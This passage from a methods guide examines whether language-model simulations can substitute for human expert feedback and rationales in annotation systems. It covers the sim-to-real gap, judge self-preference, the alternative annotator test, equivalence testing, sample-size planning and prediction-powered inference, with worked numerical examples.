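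The upper bound also fails if experts contribute something the simulator lacks. For example, the tutoring experts' reasons raised accuracy well above what GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved by revising the codebook alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a case, in their experiments on revising chatbot answers, where the real gain was larger than the simulated one. This table shows how often a revision fixed the problem, without and with feedback. The simulated column covers all 2,000 planted errors.

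| Model revising the answer | Simulated feedback on planted errors | Real users' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% to 95.6% (+9.3 points) | 70% to 89% (+19 points) |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% to 77.9% (+35.2 points) | 26% to 53% (+27 points) |

Simulation underestimated the gain for Gemini and overestimated it for Qwen. The two columns use different problems, and Gemini fixed so many planted errors unaided that feedback could add at most 13.7 points. As a share of the problems left unsolved without feedback, the simulated gain is larger for both models, at 68% against 63% for Gemini and 61% against 36% for Qwen. A gain in percentage points depends on how much room there is to improve as well as on the feedback. Real users' feedback had more room to help Gemini, so the larger gain does not necessarily mean that their feedback was better.

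The upper bound is most plausible when the feedback consists only of labels. If real reviewers supply the same labels as the simulator, except for a few that are missing or wrong at random, the system should usually do a little worse. This argument doesn't work for rationales, because real ones differ from simulated ones in too many ways.

#### The expert who knows more

Experts' additional knowledge raises a system's accuracy only if they write it down and the system can use it. They may leave out their reasons or state them in a form the method handles badly. In the tutoring project, the codebook scored slightly lower after experts edited 12 model-drafted entries.

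A simulator can also make the task easier than a real person would. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested an AI customer-service agent on 165 tasks, first with 451 people playing the customer and then with 31 simulators. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Simulated customers volunteered their order numbers and other details at once, stayed polite, and rarely objected when the agent made mistakes. A simulated expert who explains every correction in full sentences makes an annotation system's task easier in much the same way.

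All four models specially trained to imitate people or users gave success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role's instructions, not to greater realism. A low simulated score can therefore come from a simulator that plays its role poorly, so it should not be treated as a cautious estimate. When the researchers described human behavior in GPT-5-mini's prompt, some of its habits moved closer to human ones, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

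The choice of simulator can affect measured results as much as the method being tested. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 changed the agent's measured success rate by nearly nine points. The two figures can't both be useful bounds on the agent's real success rate unless we know whether each is above or below it.

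### One model in three jobs

A simulation often uses a single model to write the rationales, label the items and score the result. This is convenient, but the model's mistakes in one job may then go unnoticed in the others. For example, a model explained the dishes item and drew the rule that boredom is the right label when a task is mundane and the text shows no strong emotion. As annotator, the same model applies this rule to a text about queuing at the bank and labels it boredom. As judge, it rates the answer as well reasoned. If the writer had felt nothing in particular, only a comparison with the writer's own label would reveal the error.

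*Preference Leakage* (2025) gives a definition for part of this problem, the case where the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. Let y be the outputs of the trained model, J the related judge, and J′ an unrelated judge of similar ability. The inflation is the difference between their average scores S:

inflation = E[S_J(y)] − E[S_J′(y)]

Judges differ in ability and taste, so a raw difference between their scores is weak evidence of bias. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) therefore uses GPT models as a reference group. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each annotated the personality traits of Gemini, Claude and GPT models, and the GPT models were related to neither annotator. Switching from the Gemini annotator to the Claude one lowered the Gemini models' trait scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to the GPT models. The bias favoured related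 models, as expected, but was small on average and concentrated in certain traits.

Other results on self-preference are mixed. In *EIBench*, each of the two simulators scored its own model higher than the other simulator did. But in *AgentHallu* (2026), a GPT-5 judge did not favour GPT-5's explanations of what had gone wrong in an AI agent's work. Its scores for them differed from human scores by only 0.15 points, about as much as for other models' explanations. Because self-preference varies, researchers need to check for it in each simulation instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

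Sharing a model can also hide a real benefit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions written by Qwen. In each pair, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback itself. Qwen was right 67.6% of the time when judging its own revisions, compared with about 81% for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model is therefore worse at judging corrections it could not have made, and those are the corrections for which a project most needs an expert.

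Human gold labels remove the judge, which solves much of the problem. Even with them, a model can write rationales that suit its own way of reading a codebook, and an expert's wording may suit it less well. Using models from several companies helps only in part. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), language models labeled YouTube replies and agreed more with one another than with the human annotations. A project that uses a majority vote of models as its gold labels will count some of these shared errors as correct.

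### Simulations that researchers followed up with people

#### SimEvals

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents SimEvals, a method for predicting which explanations of a classifier's decisions would help people. SimEvals predates the use of chatbots as simulated users. It trains an ordinary machine-learning model, the agent, on the same information a participant would see, and treats the agent's accuracy as a sign of how much useful information the explanation contains.

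They compared agents with people on three tasks. For one, they used results from an earlier human study. For the other two, they recruited 20 crowd workers for each kind of explanation. LIME, SHAP, GAM and Anchors are techniques for showing how parts of the input affect a prediction. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over a baseline without explanations.

| Task | Explanation | Agent's gain | People's gain |
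|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the classifier's output | LIME | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| | Anchors | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Say whether raising one input would raise the output | LIME | 39.4 | 20.8 |
| | SHAP | 4.6 | −7.2 |
| | GAM | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| | GAM | 32.7 | 23.7 |
| | LIME | 8.6 | 7.3 |

The agents identified the clear winners, which differed between tasks. LIME was by far the best for the second task and the weakest for the third, with both agents and people. A researcher with money for only one or two human studies would have chosen well by following the agents' results.

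The size of the gain was less dependable. On the first task, people gained almost exactly as much as the agent, but the human scores had margins of error of seven to nine points, so the match may be luck. On the second task, people gained about half as much as the agent. With LIME, the agent answered 99.7% of those questions correctly and people 69.4%, partly because some participants never worked out how to use the explanation. SHAP and GAM gave the agent small gains, but people scored lower with them than with no explanation, though those differences were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people, and that their agents lack people's cognitive biases.

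The simulation also improved the human study. The agents could not reliably detect the fault in the training data from ten or fewer examples, so the researchers showed participants 1,000 examples at a time as scatter plots. Without the simulation, they might have shown people too few examples and concluded that the explanations were useless.

#### DxHF

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated annotators with an adjustable amount of error. DxHF is an interface for people who compare two long chatbot answers and choose the more helpful one. It splits each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two answers.

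In the simulation, a language model scored the helpfulness of each answer, either as a whole or claim by claim. The simulated annotator then chose answer A over answer B with probability

P(A) = exp(β · s(A)) / [exp(β · s(A)) + exp(β · s(B))]

where s is the score and β sets how consistently the annotator picks the answer with the higher score. Suppose A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6. At β = 0 the annotator tosses a coin, at β = 2 it picks A 60% of the time, and at β = 10 it picks A 88% of the time. Shi and colleagues could therefore ask which kind of annotator the interface would help, and did not have to assume a perfect one.

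On 50 pairs of answers, the version with relevance ranking and links was the most accurate at every level of β. Splitting the text into claims helped most reliably when β was below 2, so the simulation predicted that the interface would mainly help unreliable annotators. Part of that advantage may come from how the scores are calculated. The paper describes a split answer's score as the average over its claims, but the printed formula adds them up. If the program also added them, an answer with ten claims at 0.8 would score 8, and one with ten claims at 0.6 would score 6. At β = 1, the annotator would then pick the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the unsplit answers, without any more information about either.

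The study with people does not have that problem. Each of 160 participants made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface. Their choices matched the dataset's recorded preferences 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. This difference of 4.7 points rose to 6.4 when participants who reported complete certainty were excluded. The increase fits the prediction, though β controls how consistently someone chooses, not how certain they feel.

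A smaller study with 36 people tested the interface with one feature removed at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without links and about 63% without ranking. The full version had also scored higher than the one without links in the simulation. But each version received only 108 judgements in the study with people, so the full version's lead there is a single judgement.

The simulation left out time. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per comparison, or five hours per 1,000, and produced about 47 more correct choices. A project might get more from those five hours by having a second person check the difficult pairs. The simulated annotators also gave equal weight to every claim they compared, whereas people read selectively. One participant worried that with DxHF "you do not read the text as a whole". An annotation team that simulates expert rationales likewise overlooks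 the time experts need, because a model can write a 300-word rationale in almost no time and an expert may take several minutes.

#### A method that coped with human ratings

Real feedback can differ from simulated feedback and still work about as well. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) presents a method that learns what an AI agent should do from ratings of short recordings of its behaviour. In the simulation, a program computed the ratings from the task's built-in score. Human participants often gave different ratings to recordings with similar scores, yet the method performed only slightly differently with their ratings. This is good evidence that simulated and human ratings have nearly the same effect on this method, but we can infer little from it about written reasons, which vary in many more ways than ratings do.

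### What a simulation can establish

Simulation works well for checking that the software works. A simulated reviewer can send a system thousands of comments and expose a memory that fills up, a prompt that grows too long or a rule that overwrites another. The comments do not need to be realistic for this, but they should include some that are empty, contradictory or badly formatted.

A simulation can also show that a method is able to use correct information. If a system does better with matching model rationales than with labels alone or with mismatched rationales, it learns something beyond the label from at least one kind of text. This is worth knowing before asking experts to write anything, even if their text turns out to be harder to use.

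Simulation is also good for testing single components, because the researcher can replay the same comments with one component switched off. A drop in accuracy shows that the component matters for those comments, but the absence of a drop is harder to interpret. For instance, ARIA flags an old rule when an expert's newer explanation contradicts it. If a simulated expert never contradicts its earlier explanations, this feature would have nothing to flag and would look useless, even though it might be essential for a team whose policies change every month.

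Failure under simulated feedback can be more informative than success, because a method that cannot improve with accurate, detailed feedback on every mistake will probably not improve with a busy expert's occasional remarks. Jiang and colleagues designed their experiment around this idea. Detailed comments did help the models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with them, 26.7 points more than with feedback that only marked its answer wrong. That is a difference of eight problems out of the 30 in the 2024 competition.

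Yet every model fell short of the accuracy it could have reached by acting on all the feedback. On AIME, even the best models remained 15 to 25% below it. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option that the reviewer had already rejected. These models are now old, and newer ones may respond better to correction. The result also depends on the feedback being good, so the researchers separated failures caused by poor comments from failures to follow clear ones. If an annotation system fails to follow clear corrections in simulation, the team can fix that fault without using any of its experts' time.

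## How to validate a simulation before relying on it

A team needs some real expert feedback to test whether a model can stand in for its experts, but perhaps less than it expects. Experts have to explain only the items that the system learns from, because the items used to measure accuracy need only gold labels, which most annotation datasets already have. The tutoring experts each explained 60 labels in 2.8 hours. At that pace, three experts could each explain 100 items in under five hours.

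### Choosing the claim to test

The team should first write down which claim its study needs, because each one takes a different comparison.

| Claim | What to compare | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Content agreement | The model's and the experts' reasons for the same items | The model agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another |
| Equal effect | One system's accuracy with each kind of rationale | The difference lies within a margin that the team set beforehand |
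| Equal ranking | Several systems' order with each kind of rationale | The same system wins wherever the experts' rationales clearly separate two systems |

To check whether the simulation ranks competing systems in the same order as expert rationales do, the team has to run those systems with expert rationales. It then already knows which system works better with experts, so the check is useful only if it justifies trusting the simulation in comparisons the team has not run with experts.

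Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, describe a check from search engine research that takes less work. A "tester" is a pair of systems where researchers already know which is better, and a simulator passes if it ranks that one higher. An annotation team could pair a system that retrieves relevant past cases with a copy that retrieves random ones. Given five pairs, a simulator that guesses at random would get all five right about 3% of the time, but at least four right 19% of the time, so a handful of pairs is the minimum. Passing easy pairs is also weak evidence that a simulator can rank two methods of similar quality.

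*User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a later overview by the same two researchers, lists five properties of a good simulator. It should behave as real users do (validity), be something researchers can understand and adjust, make decisions that follow a plausible account of how people think, vary as people do, and learn during the interaction. A language model with a fixed prompt that explains one item at a time does poorly on the last two. Balog and Zhai do not demand perfection. Search researchers have long used incomplete relevance judgments, which hardly change the ranking of the search engines they compare. This is reassuring for equal ranking, but not for equal effect, which depends on the size of the gain.

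### Collecting the expert rationales

The team should randomly sample the items on which the system would ask for feedback, because picking them by hand would probably over-represent clear cases. Each expert gets the same information as the simulator: the item, the codebook, the annotator model's answer and the gold label. The experts write their rationales before they see any from the model, because a fluent one could influence their own. They also work separately so that the team can measure how much they agree.

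The experts' form needs an option to reject the gold label. Suppose the experts reject 12 of 100 labels. The team can first compare the model's rationales with the experts' on the 88 accepted items, where only the reasons differ. It can then compare them on all 100 items, including the experts' objections and corrected labels, which is closer to real reviewing. If the model's rationales do well in the first comparison and badly in the second, the simulation's main fault is that the model's rationales justify bad labels.

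Validation is worthless if the human data are poor, and human evaluations are often poorly documented. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 language-technology papers in which people judged long model-written texts, and checked each for 20 details that a reader would need to interpret or repeat the study. The median paper included seven. Only about half described the instructions to annotators, 46% reported how much annotators agreed, and 9% reported statistics such as confidence intervals or tests. None used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs. Papers that gave the number of annotators most often had three.

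Mei and colleagues counted a detail as present if a paper mentioned it at all, so the documentation is probably worse than these figures suggest. But researchers may have given good instructions without mentioning them in the paper, so the survey measures what readers can check, not how well researchers ran their studies. A validation study has to be documented well enough for readers to check it, because other people will rely on its result. It should at least report who the experts were, what instructions they received, how often they agreed, and how many items the team used and why.

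### Comparing reasons item by item

To compare reasons, the team first has to sort free text into categories it can count. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, by Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), is a useful example. The study compared writing teachers' comments on student essays with comments from six language models. Two of the researchers defined seven types of comment, such as pointing out a mistake or asking for more detail. They labelled batches of 50 comments separately and revised the definitions until they agreed well (kappa of 0.77).

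Comparing comments by type revealed differences that a reader of single comments would miss. In the composition course, praise made up 27% of the teacher's comments on first drafts and 85% on final drafts. Gemini 2 Flash, prompted without information about the types, gave no praise at either stage. Mistral-7B produced every type at least once, so it would have passed a check that looked only for that, but more than half of its comments asked for more detail.

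Comment types are too coarse for comparing rationales. The coding scheme has to record which considerations each writer relied on and where two rationales contradict each other. For example, the person who explained the dishes item mentioned repetition and dislike, while the model cited a routine task and the lack of strong emotion. Suppose a second person mentions repetition and obligation. If the coders treat "routine" as repetition, each pair of rationales shares one of the three considerations they mention between them. Counting only overlap would make the model appear to agree with the people as well as they agree with each other, even though "no strong emotion" contradicts the first person's "I hate the repetitive nature of dishes".

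The team should also test its measure of agreement before using it. Two experts' rationales for the same item should score clearly higher than rationales for different items with the same label. Word overlap failed this check on the students' rationales for Reddit posts.

A model can do the coding if the team checks it. Almousa and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the full set of comments, then validated its labels. The labels agreed with those of human coders (kappa of 0.78), passed the alternative annotator test described below, and led to the same conclusions as human labels on 400 comments. The last check is the most useful here because Gemini was also one of the six models compared and might have mislabelled its own comments in its favour.

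### The alternative annotator test

A simulation's agreement with an expert should be compared with the agreement between experts, since even experts give different reasons. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) sets out a statistical test based on this idea for labels, which requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. Suppose Anna is left out. On each item, the researcher checks whether Anna or the model agrees with more of the remaining annotators. Let ρ(model) be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Anna, and ρ(Anna) the share on which she does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats Anna if the data allow the researcher to reject the hypothesis that

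ρ(model) ≤ ρ(Anna) − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The size of the allowance, ε, can decide the result. If the model does better than Anna on 12 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 68, then ρ(model) is 0.80 and ρ(Anna) is 0.88. At the ε of 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues recommend for experts, the model beats Anna (p of about 0.02), even though she did better more often. At 0.1, their recommended value for crowd workers, it does not. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. A pass at 0.2 means that the model is good enough for its price, but a claim of content agreement needs a much smaller allowance.

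#### What changes for free text

For free text, a similarity score replaces label matching. Calderon and colleagues tried this on short descriptions of abstract shapes, using a standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The four models they tested had almost the same average similarity to people, between 0.77 and 0.79, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed. It beat 66% of the annotators, while each of the others beat at most 20%.

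Automatic scores can miss negation, so a better way to compare two rationales would be to measure the share of considerations they have in common, with a penalty for contradictions. Even with this measure, typical answers score well on the test. Calderon et al. prove that, for labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score. A model that always gives the most common reason would probably do well too, although it would reproduce none of the experts' individual habits.

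If only one expert is available, the team can recruit non-experts and test whether the model or a non-expert comes closer to the expert. If the model does, this shows only that it is a better substitute than a non-expert.

#### When different experts explain different items

The original test needs the same annotators on every item, which busy specialists may not manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its program repeatedly draws a random set of items with at least three human annotations for each, replaces one of them with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it may fall no lower than 0.56.

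About 100 items were often enough. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each model and dataset. Results varied widely by task, from the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where every model passed, to persuasiveness, where none did.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree. This threshold could rule out many comparisons of rationales. If three experts give unrelated reasons for the same label, the team has no shared standard to judge the model against and should find out why the experts differ before testing a substitute.

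The standard version is also one-sided. It rejects a model that lowers agreement too much but accepts one that raises it. That makes sense for a team that wants to replace annotators, but a simulated expert who is clearer and more consistent than the real ones makes the system look better than it will be in use. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version that also rejects such a model. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) had already applied a two-sided test to labels in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* The test showed that a model could replace a person on film ratings without changing agreement by more than the margin (p = 0.004), but it did not establish this for fact-checking (p = 0.155).

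### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

To test whether model-generated rationales have the same effect as expert ones, the team runs the same system with each kind and compares accuracy on test items not used in the feedback. The team should also run the system with labels only and with mismatched rationales, to check that it uses the rationales at all.

Suppose accuracy is 75% in both conditions, and each has its own 50 test items. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference and asks how surprising the data would be if that were true. Here they are not surprising at all. But they would also be unsurprising if the true difference were large. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between samples of this size, is

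√(2 · 0.75 · 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.087

and 1.96 times that is 0.17. The observed difference of zero is therefore compatible with either kind of rationale being up to about 17 points better. If a non-significant result counted as proof of equality, the easiest way to validate a simulation would be to test it on very few items.

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The team chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. It then needs enough evidence to reject this assumption in both directions. With an observed difference d and standard error SE, the two one-sided tests are

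(d + m) / SE > 1.645 and (d − m) / SE < −1.645

The first test rules out a difference of −m or lower, and the second rules out a difference of +m or higher. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 · SE, lies between −m and +m. The confidence level is 90% because each test allows a 5% risk of error on its own side.

Now suppose the team uses the same 400 test items in both conditions. The system with expert rationales gets 22 items right that the system with model rationales gets wrong, the reverse happens on 18 items, and the two agree on the rest. The difference is 1 point in the experts' favour, with a standard error of 1.58 points, so the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to +3.6. This establishes equivalence within 5 points but not within 3. With 50 items and a split of 3 to 2, the interval would run from −5.3 to +9.3, which would establish neither a difference nor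 equivalence.

Two models can pass an equivalence test even when one is probably slightly better. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two models' ratings on a five-point scale with an equivalence margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference was +0.002 to +0.229, which is within the margin but entirely above zero.

#### Setting the margin

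The team has to choose the equivalence margin before it sees the results, and must have a practical reason for the choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin to treat the best models as equivalent, because 30 to 48 points separated them from the next group. The paper also gives results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the choice matters. A margin calculated from the data afterwards is weaker evidence because, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains, it shows only which larger differences the data rule out, not that smaller ones are unimportant.

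For rationales, the equivalence margin must be smaller than the improvement that expert rationales add over labels alone. In the invented example with five conditions, they added only 2 points, so a 5-point margin would count labels without rationales as equivalent to labels with expert ones. A 1-point margin would be sensible but would require thousands of test items.

### How many items and how many runs

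When the two conditions use different items, the number needed in each to detect a difference δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is accuracy, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power). At 75% accuracy and a difference of 5 points, n is about 1,180.

Testing both conditions on the same items lowers the number because many items are easy or hard with either kind of rationale, and those cancel out. Only the items on which exactly one condition is right affect the comparison. If q is their share, the formula becomes

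n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (q − δ²) / δ²

The table gives the numbers for a difference or margin of 5 points. The last column assumes that the two kinds of rationale are equally good.

| Design | To detect a difference | To show equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Different items | 1,180 per condition | 1,285 per condition |
| Same items, exactly one condition right on 20% | 620 | 685 |
| Same items, exactly one condition right on 10% | 310 | 340 |

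With a margin of 3 points instead of 5, the last figure rises from 340 to about 950. To use these smaller numbers, the team has to record which result belongs to which item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) could not apply a paired test to 5,000 items because the results for each condition were stored separately, with no link between them.

These numbers also assume that the system would produce the same labels if the team ran it again. A system that searches for a codebook may end up with a different one each time, and testing on more items does nothing to reduce that variation. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. When every run has its own test items, the variance of the difference between methods A and B is

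(σ²(A) + v(A)) / n(A) + (σ²(B) + v(B)) / n(B)

where σ² is the variation between runs, v is the variation due to the choice of test items, and n is the number of runs. A larger test set shrinks v but leaves σ² as it was. If all runs share one test set, as they usually do, the result applies to that test set.

A study can have too few runs to show that two training methods perform equally well. In one study, two methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but with two runs of each, the researchers could not establish that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. They later calculated that such a study had about a 3% chance of establishing this. Even if the methods had been exactly equal, the researchers would have needed 12 runs of each for an 80% chance.

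If an annotation system's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, testing against a 5-point margin takes about four runs with each kind of rationale, and testing against a 3-point margin takes about nine. Each run should use a different subset of the expert rationales. If every run uses the same 100, the team can't tell how much the result would change with another 100.

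### Stretching a few expert judgments

A team may want to know how often the model's reasons match an expert's across thousands of items when experts have time to judge only a few hundred. A model can judge the rest, but its errors would then bias the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a method that estimates this bias from the items that both the experts and the model have judged, then subtracts it from the model's overall result.

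Suppose a judge model checks 2,000 rationales and says that 80% match the experts' reasons. On another 200, both the judge and an expert give a verdict. The judge accepts 162 (81%) and the expert 144 (72%), so the judge is 9 points too generous. The corrected estimate is

80% + (72% − 81%) = 71%

If the judge and the expert disagree on 26 of the 200, the corrected figure has a 95% margin of error of about 5.1 points. The expert's verdicts alone would give 72% with a margin of 6.2 points, so the 2,000 model judgments narrow the margin about as much as 90 more expert judgments would. The uncorrected figure of 80% has the smallest margin, 1.8 points, but is badly wrong.

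A poor judge can make the corrected estimate noisier than one based on the expert's verdicts alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) addresses this by weighting the model's contribution and choosing the weight from the data. A weight of 0 uses only the expert's verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives the calculation above. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), researchers who count model judgments as human ones when planning a study overestimate their chance of detecting an effect and collect too few human judgments.

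The correction also requires that the judge's verdicts do not depend on the expert data used to correct them, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. If the team rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 expert verdicts, the judge will show less bias on those items than on the other 2,000.

Feedback loops limit the correction more seriously, because it works for an average over a fixed set of items, such as the share of acceptable rationales. In an annotation system, the first round of rationales changes the codebook, which changes the mistakes in the second round and therefore which items need a rationale. The team can know that 71% of the model's rationales match the experts' reasons without knowing what codebook the experts' rationales would have produced. Mismatches also differ in their effects, since one wrong rule about boredom could affect hundreds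 of later labels and ten badly worded rationales might affect none. The team can use the correction to measure the finished system's accuracy, but it still has to run the whole loop with each kind of feedback to compare them.

### Testing the weak points and reporting them

A random sample mostly contains ordinary items, but the substitution is most likely to fail on difficult ones. The team should therefore add extra items that the annotator model got wrong or that divided the experts, and report them separately so that they do not distort the overall average. Results can also differ between parts of one task. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The equivalent for the dishes item would be a separate result for boredom and "no emotion".

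The team should also repeat the comparison with rationales from a second model, preferably from another company. In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. If only one model's rationales have the same effect as the experts', the team has validated only that model's rationales. Balog and Zhai warn that a simulator may behave differently when its provider updates the model, so the team should record the exact version and repeat at least a small part of the study after a change.

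The write-up should claim only what the evidence supports. For example, a team might write that, on radiology reports, rationales from one named model kept this system's accuracy within 3 points of its accuracy with expert rationales. They might add that accuracy was 6 points lower on reports where the experts had disagreed, and that the model generated rationales supporting 11 of the 12 labels the experts rejected. Someone building a similar system could then see that the simulation is usable for routine reports but that disputed ones still need an expert.
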